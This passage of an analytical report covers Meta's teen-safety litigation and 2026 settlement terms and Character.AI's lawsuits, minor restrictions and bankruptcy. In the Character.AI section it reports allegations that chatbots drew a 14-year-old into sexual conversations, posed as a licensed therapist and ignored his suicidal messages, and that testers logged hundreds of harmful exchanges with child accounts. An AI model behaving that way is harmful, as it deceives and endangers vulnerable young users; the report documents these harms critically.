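| TikTok | 50% |

Instagram's failure rate was close to the 64% in the earlier study, but the two are not directly comparable because the newer audit also counted hard-to-find features as failures. Both studies, like Wood's counts of announced changes, give every tool equal weight regardless of how many teenagers it protects.

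### Suing over design

To avoid Section 230, plaintiffs have focused on the companies' products and what the companies said about them. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately sued Meta over the company's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, rather than as a publisher.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The $6 million award consisted of $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google’s YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026). Both companies are appealing. Meta can easily afford its share, but more than 3,300 similar lawsuits were pending in California's state courts in June 2026. If Meta had to pay as much in every one, the total would be about $14 billion. The real cost would probably be much lower, since many plaintiffs will have weaker cases and each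 must show that the design caused their own injuries.

New Mexico's case had two parts, the first a jury trial over whether Meta had misled the public about the risks of its platforms. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who had used a platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. They counted 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million. That count equals about 42% of the 180,116 teenagers who used Instagram in New Mexico in an average month between 2018 and 2024.

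Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second part. On 6 August 2026, he ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the community as a whole, and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. That brought the total to $942 million, or about $4,800 for each teenager who was using Instagram in the state in March 2024. An award of this size, if it survives appeal, would make Meta pay for much more of any harm it causes.

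*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Biedscheid also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The limit is about three hours a day, so it would mainly affect heavy users. It applies only in New Mexico and depends on Meta determining users' ages, which federal privacy law makes difficult for children under 13. The order sets no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal. KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that the company also plans to appeal the jury's verdict.

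The judge accepted part of Meta's defence, finding that its platforms had benefits and that other companies shared responsibility. Snapchat, for example, was the main platform criminals used for sextortion, in which they threaten to expose a victim's sexual images. He also said his remedy should not make Meta's platforms uncompetitive. Restricting only one company could send teenagers to its rivals.

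Other cases ended without a verdict. In June 2026 YouTube settled on confidential terms with R.K.C., a 16-year-old from Florida who said he had become addicted to social media after starting at about eight. All the defendants in a Kentucky school district's case settled before trial for a combined $27 million. In October, Meta settled with two young women, S.J. and K.D.B., the second of them after jury selection had begun, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). That left Snap as the only defendant in their trial. When settlement terms are secret, other companies cannot tell how much a missing protection might cost them.

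### Lawsuits or pending legislation

Meta denies that legal or regulatory pressure led it to create Teen Accounts. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Instagram’s Protections for Teens Reinforce the Need for Safety-by-Design Regulation* (2024) finds this denial unconvincing. Meta announced the accounts the same week a US House committee was due to consider the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care in their design to avoid harming children's mental health. The Senate had passed the bill 91 to 3 that July. The committee's schedule may explain the announcement's date, but Meta must have begun building Teen Accounts well before that week.

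Litigation fits the longer timetable better. Lawyers for the states stressed that Meta changed its defaults only after they sued in October 2023. Fogu's testimony complicates this argument, because he agreed that the presentation he helped prepare in July 2023 had been the "catalyst" for Teen Accounts. But the threat of a lawsuit was older than the presentation. According to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta and the states agreed in 2021, and again in 2023, to pause the time limits for suing. Meta therefore had reason to expect a case at least two years before the states filed it.

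Meta also had commercial reasons to act. The same order cites a 2023 Instagram presentation which found that teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. Another internal document described Teen Accounts as part of a "public affairs strategy" to improve relations with parents. A protection that keeps parents, and teenagers tired of the app, from leaving brings in some revenue, so it costs the company less than the 2020 forecasts suggested.

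Launching the accounts also carried a legal risk. Ratcliff argues that the accounts show a safer design was feasible, which can help plaintiffs who must prove that the company had an alternative. Meta launched them anyway, a month before the federal ruling that kept account privacy out of the states' design claims, so it could not yet rely on that ruling.

Both pressures probably mattered. Years of legal threats had increased the legal risk of leaving teenagers' accounts public, and the bill's progress made it likely that Congress would soon require changes. The evidence cannot show which mattered more, or whether Meta would have acted on either alone. New knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since a Meta researcher had recommended private accounts for all teenagers five years earlier.

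## Meta's 2026 settlement and the terms that depend on its rivals

On 26 August 2026, eight days after the states' trial against Meta began in Oakland, California, a federal judge signed a settlement that will limit how long most American teenagers can spend on Instagram and Facebook. Stricter limits will follow if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar rules. This condition addresses companies' frequent argument that protecting users sooner would have meant losing them to competitors.

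### What Meta agreed to do

The other parties are the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made its own deal, while New Mexico and Florida stayed out. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that compared the signed documents with the public announcements, reports that Meta denied liability and that the agreement sets no legal standard for other cases. The settlement ends the states' consumer protection and children's privacy claims, but individuals and school districts can continue their lawsuits. Most of Meta's obligations last ten years.

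| Subject | Setting for users aged 13 to 17 | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook combined | Messaging, settings, and videos of 22 minutes or more |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6am | Messaging and settings |
| Notifications | Off from 10pm to 7am and during school hours | Security alerts; messages during school hours |
| Interruptions | Pauses after 60 and 90 minutes a day; a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use | – |
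| Likes | Numbers hidden | – |
| Feed | Option of a chronological feed from accounts the teenager follows | Personalised feed stays on unless the teenager or a parent changes it |

The time limit, the night block and the setting that hides likes are on by default, and only a supervising parent can loosen them. The chronological feed and the control that turns off autoplay are optional, and few teenagers are likely to use them if they behave as they did with Instagram's earlier optional tools. Because of the exception for long videos, a teenager who has spent two hours on short clips can still watch a 25-minute video.

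Hiding likes reverses an earlier decision. Meta tested the idea in 2020 after its research linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health in some teenagers, according to the newsletter Platformer. The attorneys general alleged that Meta estimated the change would cut advertising revenue by 1% and then chose not to make it the default. Meta has long called the test's results inconclusive.

To apply these settings, Meta must estimate or verify the age of every user in the participating states within a year. If it uses a commercial method, that method may misclassify no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. These error rates exclude users who deliberately get around the check, so the share of teenagers who get adult settings could be higher. Meta's own methods can have somewhat higher error rates at first. If Meta has not assessed a new user's age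 within 14 days, it must apply most of the teenage restrictions, even if the user claims to be an adult.

Meta and a committee of attorneys general will together choose an independent auditor, who will produce five annual reports. The auditor can see internal documents and raw data, and Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, who expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential. The auditor must publish summaries, but parents probably won't see the data behind them.

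### Why the published totals differ

Officials and reporters have described the same settlement as worth $12 billion, $17 billion or $18 billion. PPC Land worked out the first two totals from the payment schedules.

| Payment | Guaranteed | Depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to the states | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion |
| States' legal costs | $0.08 billion | – |
| Separate privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica | $0.46 billion | – |
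| Total | $12.19 billion | $5.02 billion |

The settlement totals $17.21 billion, close to the $17.1 billion maximum that several attorneys general announced. They said $12.1 billion of that was guaranteed. Almost half a billion dollars of the total settles complaints about Facebook sharing users' data, which are unrelated to teenagers' safety.

Meta (2026) put the total at about $18 billion, with $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion dependent on rivals. Its list of participants includes Texas, whose separate settlement exceeds $1 billion according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta's announcement does not show how it calculated the total, but the instalments in the main agreement add up to $16.68 billion, and adding Texas would bring that to roughly $18 billion.

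The guaranteed instalments come to $1.17 billion a year, less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate. The payments alone are therefore unlikely to change Meta's decisions much. Losing the trial was the larger threat, since Meta had warned that damages could exceed $1.4 trillion.

### The clauses on Snap, TikTok and YouTube

"Industry-Wide Adoption" occurs in a state when Snap, TikTok and YouTube all have restrictions there equivalent to Meta's. Each company can meet this condition by signing a binding agreement with the state, becoming subject to a law that imposes the same duties, or adopting the restrictions voluntarily and having an independent auditor certify them. All three must also have age checks at least as strict as Meta's and accept at least five years of audits.

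Meta must then reduce its daily limit to one hour per app and two hours across all its apps. It must also expand the night block to run from 10pm to 7am. Industry-wide adoption also requires Meta to keep the time limit and night block for ten years. If the rivals never join, Meta can drop both after five.

For the states to collect the extra $5 billion, any of the three rivals with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe a state at least as much as Meta's conditional payments to that state, or a group of states must meet the same test together. The profit threshold appears to exempt Snap, which is much smaller than the others. If Congress required every platform to adopt the limits but ordered no payments, Meta would have to tighten its own limits but would owe the states nothing more. The states would therefore receive more money from settlements with the rivals than from a law that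 protects teenagers equally well.

A new app could also undo industry-wide adoption. It counts as a competitor if it has at least 5 million monthly teenage users in the United States and they average at least 30 minutes a day on it, both for four months in a row. It must also compete for the same leisure time and let users share videos and images. If the new app does not accept equivalent restrictions, the condition no longer holds and Meta can return to the two-hour limit. States do not have to repay money they have already received.

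Apps used mainly for messaging, video editing, virtual reality, gaming or AI chatbots do not count as new competitors. If teenagers left Instagram for a chatbot, Meta could not use that as a reason to relax its limits, and the agreement would not put pressure on the chatbot's maker.

Under another clause, a participating state that settles similar claims with Snap, TikTok or YouTube on easier terms for age checks, time limits or audits must offer Meta terms at least as favourable. If Meta accepts tighter time limits from another state within two years, it must apply them in all the participating states.

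### When each platform waits for the other

Platformer describes Meta's position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restricting teenagers earns a platform $30 million a year through lower legal costs and better relations with parents, but costs it $20 million because teenagers use the platform less. If only one platform restricts them, it also loses $40 million in revenue to the other.

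| Choice | Platform A | Platform B | Platform B, if holding out alone costs it $50m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither restricts | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only A restricts | −$30m | +$40m | −$10m |
| Both restrict | +$10m | +$10m | +$10m |

In the first two columns, if A restricts, B earns $40 million by not restricting and only $10 million by restricting too. If A doesn't restrict, B would lose $30 million by restricting alone. B therefore doesn't restrict whatever A does, and A reasons the same way. Both earn nothing, although each could have earned $10 million if both had restricted.

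The last column adds $50 million in legal costs for a platform that holds out alone. If A restricts, B now prefers to join, because it would gain $10 million by joining and lose $10 million by holding out. But neither wants to go first, so each platform restricts teenagers only if the other does. This happens when g, the gain from restricting, is between c + s − x and c + s, where c is the revenue lost through lower use, s is the revenue that moves to a rival, and x is the extra cost of holding out alone. Above that range, a platform restricts whatever its rival does, and below it, the platform never restricts.

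The settlement plausibly raises x. Experts told Bansal and Hendrix that other platforms will now find it harder to argue that stronger protections are impossible, and the states have billions of dollars to gain by pursuing those platforms. Meta has accepted the two-hour limit regardless of what its rivals do, but it will not have to impose the one-hour limit alone.

However, the payment condition makes joining less attractive to the rivals. In the example, B is $20 million better off joining than holding out, so a demand for $25 million a year would make it hold out. A state could get the safety terms more easily by dropping the demand for money, but it might then lose Meta's conditional payments.

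The 1998 settlement with American tobacco companies protected those that signed early. Their payments fell if they lost market share to companies that had not signed, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’*. Meta's payments, by contrast, rise if its competitors join, and it gets no refund for teenagers who leave before then.

### Whether restricted teenagers move to other apps

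Meta defends the clauses on rivals by saying that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". Research on other users supports part of this claim. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the US government's case that Meta had a monopoly, partly because of evidence that people switch between Meta's apps and TikTok or YouTube. That evidence included an experiment by John List, an economist Meta had hired. People paid to use Facebook or Instagram less spent some of that time on competing apps instead.

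An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Participants spent less time online overall and more time on offline activities such as watching television and seeing friends. TikTok was much less popular then, so people had fewer close substitutes. Neither experiment tested a daily limit on teenagers, who may behave differently, especially if their friends face the same limit.

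Saying that teenagers will "simply move" to rival apps therefore overstates the risk, though the risk is real. If a two-hour limit cuts a teenager's daily Instagram use from three hours to two, and the teenager spends half of the lost hour on TikTok, their total use falls by only 30 minutes, while Meta loses the full hour. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted by Gazetteer SF, worries that some teenagers will move to more dangerous services or to generative AI, though this is speculation.

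The two-hour limit may not reduce teenagers' use by much. Sharma (2026), in *Two Reasons Meta’s Settlement with State Attorneys General is a Win*, cites a 2023 Gallup survey in which teenagers averaged 0.9 hours a day on Instagram and 0.3 hours on Facebook. Sharma concludes that the limit will mainly affect the heaviest users. They may need it most, but the averages don't show how many there are.

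A one-hour limit per app would matter more, and it would affect Meta's rivals most. In the same survey, average daily use was 1.9 hours for YouTube and 1.5 hours for TikTok, but slightly under one hour for Instagram.

### Whether Meta is paying states to burden its competitors

Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, describes the conditional $5 billion as a "bounty" that Meta pays state officials for imposing its rules on competitors. Keller, a specialist in internet law, has found no precedent for it. Techdirt's *Meta Just Paid Nearly $17 Billion* (2026) similarly argues that Meta has bought the chance to write child-safety rules for every other platform. On this view, the agreement resembles Zenith's support for a television caption law that would bind its competitors.

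The Gallup figures make this reading plausible. But Meta would have to tighten its own limits and pay another $5 billion if the plan worked, so it has reasons not to want its rivals to join. Before signing, the states had also begun to act against those rivals. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat "You're next" and said each faced state lawsuits or investigations.

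OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, also called the harm an industry-wide problem. That would give the states a good reason to pursue other companies, but they would still have a conflict of interest, because a state that agrees to weaker terms with YouTube, or loses in court, could forfeit money from Meta. Even if a lawsuit against YouTube is well founded, people may now suspect that the state brought it partly for that money.

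### Free speech and privacy

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials pressure a company to restrict speech they could not lawfully restrict themselves. His clearest example is the settlement's rule on likes. In 2025 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked a California law with a similar rule because the state had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health.

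The judgment states that Meta and the other parties agreed to the terms voluntarily. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that a voluntary agreement can avoid the constitutional objections that blocked a one-hour limit in Virginia. Kosseff replies that a company facing a possible $1.4 trillion loss was hardly free to refuse, and that Meta cannot give up its users' rights on their behalf. The second objection is stronger because the teenagers and adults whose access will change were not parties to the case, whereas companies often settle under pressure. Courts have not resolved the wider constitutional question. Three weeks before the agreement, another federal judge ruled that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech.

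The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects more to the surveillance. Meta must assess the ages of adults as well as teenagers, look for users' secondary accounts and monitor whether apparent adults behave like teenagers. EFF (2026) points out that the agreement limits how often Meta may mistake teenagers for adults, but not the reverse. Adults misclassified as teenagers can only appeal. The attorneys general also did not promise to refrain from seeking the data for their own investigations.

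Parental supervision also involves a trade-off. A teenager who wants looser limits must link their account to a parent's, which lets the parent see the usernames of everyone who messages them. Parents also receive alerts about repeated searches related to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These alerts could help a teenager in crisis, unless the parents are abusive.

EFF also fears that the states could use the rules on age-inappropriate content to press Meta to hide information about sexuality or reproductive health. Meta has already cited its policy on restricted goods when removing information about abortion medication. The settlement mostly keeps Meta's existing content rules, but state officials can now take Meta to court if they think it is breaking them.

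The attorneys general defend the package as a response to features known to harm children. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) emphasises that the limits are defaults parents can lift, and that the changes will come within months. The agreement also requires Meta to delete most data it collects only for age checks, but sets no exact deadline. These points answer the claim that the limits are absolute, but not the objection that all users must have their age assessed.

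From 25 January 2027, New York, by contrast, will prohibit platforms from showing personalised feeds to users they know to be under 18, or notifying them about those feeds between midnight and 6am, unless a parent consents. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the rules apply to every platform that meets their size and design tests. Competitors therefore face the same restrictions at once, and nobody has to pay the state to extend them. But the rules set no daily time limit, so they would not by themselves bring about industry-wide adoption under Meta's settlement.

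### TikTok's agreement with Alabama

TikTok settled with Alabama a month after Meta's deal. Keller finds some of the settlement's wording identical to Meta's but its product commitments "pretty weak" in comparison. Alabama gets $116.2 million at first, and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok.

About 61% of Alabama's possible $300 million depends on other states, so Alabama has a financial reason to encourage them to accept TikTok's offer, even if they could get better protections by holding out. By comparison, about 29% of Meta's maximum payment depends on other companies.

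Alabama is also a party to Meta's agreement. If TikTok's terms on age checks, time limits or audits are easier, Meta may be able to demand similar relief there. The clause meant to stop states from favouring a rival could then weaken protections Alabama had already secured. The average state's conditional share of Meta's money is about $98 million. TikTok's first payment is larger, so it may satisfy the payment test for TikTok in Alabama. But the state would still need equivalent safety terms from TikTok, YouTube and Snap.

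### What is in force

The judgment took effect on 27 August 2026, but many of the changes for teenagers are not due until 2027.

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 26 September 2026 | First payment to the states |
| 26 October 2026 | Choice of an independent auditor |
| Late December 2026 | Pauses, 15-minute notices and the chronological feed option |
| Late February 2027 | Two-hour limit and night block |
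| August 2027 | Age checks for all users in participating states |

As of early December 2026, Meta is not yet required to enforce the two-hour limit. The age checks are due about six months after the limit, so until then Meta may apply the limit mainly to users it already believes are teenagers. The auditor's first public summary is more than a year away.

Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt its terms on the day it announced the settlement. Neither company responded to reporters' questions at the time. Keller's November comparison of the new agreements covered only Meta's settlement and TikTok's deal with Alabama, which is well short of industry-wide adoption. Around the same time, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass further protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.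 They did so even though a law without payments from Meta's rivals would not bring them the remaining $5 billion.

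## Character.AI: lawsuits, restrictions on minors and bankruptcy

Teenagers who reach Meta's new time limits will still be able to talk to AI chatbots. Companion chatbots are designed to maintain a personal relationship with the user, for example as a friend, romantic partner or fictional character. Character.AI, one of the most popular companion chatbot services among teenagers, barred under-18s from open-ended chat about three years after its launch and filed for bankruptcy less than a year after that.

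### A launch that Google refused

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a chatbot called LaMDA at Google and wanted to release it to the public in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The order takes this account from a plaintiff's complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage of the case.

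The two engineers left in November 2021 to found Character Technologies. The company released Character.AI on the web in September 2022 and as a phone app in May 2023. Users choose a character or create one by writing a name and description, and a language model writes the character's replies.

*Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025) quotes a 2023 podcast in which Shazeer said he wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". In an interview later that year, he said large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. This fits the earlier argument about the share of harm a firm bears, since a harmful chatbot could have damaged Google's search and advertising business, while a new company had no other business at risk.

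Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The app was free, with faster replies and exclusive content for $9.99 a month. Until the summer of 2024, it was rated for ages 12 and over in app stores. In 2025 the company said that fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18, but this figure relied on the ages users gave at sign-up, so the true share was probably higher.

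In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license the company's technology, and rehired both founders and several key employees. Dupré reports that Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI.

### Safety changes before and after the first lawsuit

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14, after using Character.AI for about ten months. She sued the company, its founders and Google on 22 October 2024, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. She alleged that chatbots had drawn him into sexual conversations, that one had posed as a licensed therapist, and that the app neither directed him to human help nor alerted an adult when he wrote about suicide.

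| Date | Event | Change for minors |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Phone app released | Rated for ages 12 and over |
| August 2024 | Google licence; founders leave | Higher age rating |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Crisis-line notice, reminder after an hour of use, clearer statement that characters are not real |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Separate, more restricted model for under-18s |
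| March 2025 | Garcia's case continues | Optional weekly report to parents |
| September 2025 | Garcia testifies to the Senate | – |
| November 2025 | Several suits pending; regulators asking questions | End of open-ended chat for under-18s |

The final protection came about three years and two months after the web launch and 13 months after Garcia's lawsuit. This lag was much shorter than Instagram's on private accounts, and the protection was stricter.

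Character.AI announced the October measures on the day Garcia sued, and the separate model only days after the Texas families sued. The company must have started work on these features before the suits were filed, because that was too little time to build them, but it may have known that a lawsuit was coming.

Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for its 2025 restriction on minors. Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) also points to the suicides and to parents' testimony in Congress. The first state laws on companion chatbots appeared at about the same time.

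The restriction probably cost the company little. Its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. If under-18s brought in 10% of that, losing them would have cost about $6.4 million a year, which is less than the company was losing every month by August 2026. Teenagers' conversations may also have been useful for training its models, but a single large jury award could have cost the company far more than losing both the revenue and the conversations.

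### What outside testers found

In 2025, adult researchers working with the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative tested the separate model for minors by posing as children and talking to the chatbots for 50 hours. They recorded 669 harmful exchanges, or about one every four and a half minutes, including sexual conversations with accounts registered to children. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, concluded the same year that companion chatbots posed an unacceptable risk to anyone under 18. Garcia cited both reports to the Senate.

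In the first test, the restricted model often failed when researchers looked for failures. The results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary teenagers saw the same material, because the researchers chose the characters and steered the conversations, and the groups were campaigning for stricter rules. But the company had promised a model that would avoid such content, and hundreds of failures in 50 hours are too many to dismiss as rare errors.

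The parental reports had a more basic weakness. A weekly email listed how long a teenager had used the app and which characters they talked to most, but not what anyone had said, and the teenager had to supply the parent's address. A parent would therefore have learned from the reports that their child was in trouble only if the child had agreed to them and the parent had then asked about an unfamiliar character's name.

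Ending open-ended chat for minors meant that Character.AI no longer had to make a model safe for them, but the protection depended on identifying them. The company began estimating users' ages from their behaviour, with an outside firm checking a photograph or identity document when needed. A teenager who passed as an adult would get the adult model, as on Instagram. Both 2025 reports came out before the restriction, so they cannot show how well it worked.

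### What the Florida court decided

Character.AI, its founders and Google asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case before hearing any evidence. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let every claim proceed except the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress on Garcia herself. Florida law usually requires physical contact for that claim, and the alleged conduct was directed at her son while she was not present.

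The defendants argued that the app was a service, so the strict rules for defective products could not apply. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, so such claims over violent video games have failed. But Conway noted that a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when a plaintiff claimed that its design had distracted a driver.

Conway separated Garcia's complaints in the same way, treating what a character said about sex or suicide as content. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from design choices, which included failing to check ages, giving users no way to report problems or block indecent material, and programming characters to imitate human mannerisms. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a ride-hailing app, because the company's own model produces the words, and a design that imitates a person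 works mainly through what it writes.

The defendants also relied on the First Amendment. Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained why words assembled by a language model were speech. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects because they communicate ideas. Conway wanted to know how the two were alike, and cited a Supreme Court justice's doubt about whether a person makes an expressive choice when the decision is left to a language model. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

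The ruling left the question open, and AP described the speech defence as rejected "at least for now". The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, criticises the judge's analysis as cursory. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope. Section 230 played no part in the ruling. A chatbot's replies come largely from the company's own software, not from other users.

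The ruling raised the expected cost of leaving minors unprotected, even though it did not settle the law. Garcia could now demand internal documents and move towards a trial, and other families could rely on Conway's reasoning.

### A settlement without a finding

In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement included the company, both founders and Google, and covered Garcia's case and four others. The filings gave no sums, according to Axios. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

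No court found Character.AI liable or decided whether its chatbots had caused a death. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and Sewell had been diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder. A court would have had to weigh his use of the app against other possible causes.

The settlement also left much of the evidence private. Garcia told the Senate that the company had refused to let her see her son's last messages because it considered them trade secrets. It therefore remains unclear when anyone at Character.AI first knew of a risk to minors. If Google's staff gave their warnings in 2021, the founders may have known before launch that people could take a chatbot's words too seriously, but those warnings were about people in general rather than minors.

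### Why the company failed

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists potential liabilities from litigation as one cause, alongside high costs.

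The costs alone were enough to sink it. Bot Mutiny relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's statement to the court:

| Item | Average or peak per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Highest revenue from subscriptions | $2.8 million |
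| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million |

In 2026 computing and staff cost about $9.5 million a month, so the company would have lost more than $4 million a month even if its revenue had always matched its best month. Its peak subscription revenue was equivalent to only about 280,000 subscribers paying $9.99 each. It added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026.

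The lawsuits may have worsened Character.AI's finances by discouraging new investors, whom it depended on to cover its losses. Still, the bankruptcy is poor evidence that liability for harm to children destroys otherwise healthy AI companies.

### The judgment-proof problem

The bankruptcy illustrates a limit on what liability can achieve. The economist Steven Shavell analysed firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm can lose no more than it owns, so it ignores any harm beyond that amount when deciding how careful to be.

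Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot company is worth $50 million and has a 10% chance of causing $200 million of harm. A protection that costs $8 million would reduce that chance to 2%. Victims always win in court, and the company pays until its money runs out.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $20m | $4m |
| Expected damages the company pays | $5m | $1m |
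| Total cost to everyone (harm plus protection) | $20m | $12m |
| Total cost to the company (damages plus protection) | $5m | $9m |

The protection would leave society as a whole $8 million better off but the company $4 million worse off, so the company doesn't buy it. A company worth more than $100 million would buy it, because cutting the risk by eight percentage points would save the company more in expected damages than the $8 million the protection costs.

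Shavell found that the problem is smaller when a court makes a firm pay only if it was careless. In the example, a company that buys the protection would then owe nothing even if harm occurred. It would compare the $8 million cost with a 10% chance of losing everything, and would buy the protection if the company was worth more than $80 million.

The problem also caps λ, the share of harm the firm pays for. A firm worth $50 million that causes $200 million of harm pays for at most 25% of it, however good the victims' lawyers are. In the earlier two-period example, a 25% share was enough to make a firm add a protection after launch, but too little to make it protect users from the start.

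Larger damages do not help once a firm has nothing left to pay them with. Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer can see whether the protection is in place. In the example, full cover would cost about $20 million without the protection and $4 million with it, so the company would save $16 million on premiums by spending $8 million on the protection.

It is less certain that this problem explains Character.AI's early decisions. The company was valued at over $1 billion when it released its app, more than enough to pay several large verdicts. But a startup's valuation depends on its future success, so a scandal that leads to lawsuits also reduces the value available to pay damages. By December 2026, the winning bids for its assets totaled just over $52 million, about 2% of what Google had agreed to pay two years earlier.

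Victims may receive little of that. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, which generally means that people with claims must seek payment from the proceeds and cannot pursue the buyer. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are usually paid first. If $30 million were left for $150 million of other claims, each claimant would get 20 cents on the dollar.

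### Suing Google and the founders

Google and the founders were important defendants because they had money that the failing startup did not. Much of Google's $2.7 billion reportedly went to the startup's shareholders under a deal announced less than three months before the first lawsuit. Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company".

Garcia had two main arguments for holding Google responsible for the harm, and Conway found both strong enough for the case to continue. The first was that Google had made a defective component, because it had allegedly invented and first built the model behind Character.AI. Publishing similar technology for anyone to use would not have been enough. The second was that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing by supplying computing services tailored to its needs while knowing of the danger.

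The founders argued that a Florida court had no authority over them. Garcia replied that they controlled the company so completely that the court should not treat them as legally separate from it. Conway let her gather evidence on this and allowed the founders to raise the objection again later. The standard was difficult to meet, because people form companies partly to limit their personal liability, and Garcia would have had to show that the founders had misused the company for an improper purpose.

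Such claims can change the calculation in Shavell's problem. Suppose a rich supplier has a probability q of having to pay the $150 million that the startup in the example cannot. The protection would save the startup $4 million in expected damages and the supplier $12 million × q. Together they gain from buying the $8 million protection if q is greater than 1/3. The supplier could then pay for it, or refuse to provide computing power until the startup adds it, much as a large buyer might make a safety feature a condition of sale.

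Suing suppliers has drawbacks. A cloud company that fears paying for its customers' mistakes may refuse to serve small customers, even careful ones. Some of the evidence that Google knew of the danger came from its own employees' research on the risks of chatbots, so such suits could also discourage other companies from doing similar research. The case was settled before a jury could decide whether the claims against Google were justified, so suppliers still have little guidance on how much they risk.

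### Whether the restriction will outlast the company

Character.AI adopted its restriction on minors voluntarily, so a new owner may be able to relax it unless a law, a settlement or the order approving the sale prevents this. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, Bot Mutiny reports. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia later set nine conditions, but the draft sale contract omitted all of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

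Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the winning bidder for the app, first offered $10 million, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). It raised its bid to more than $32 million in the auction. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

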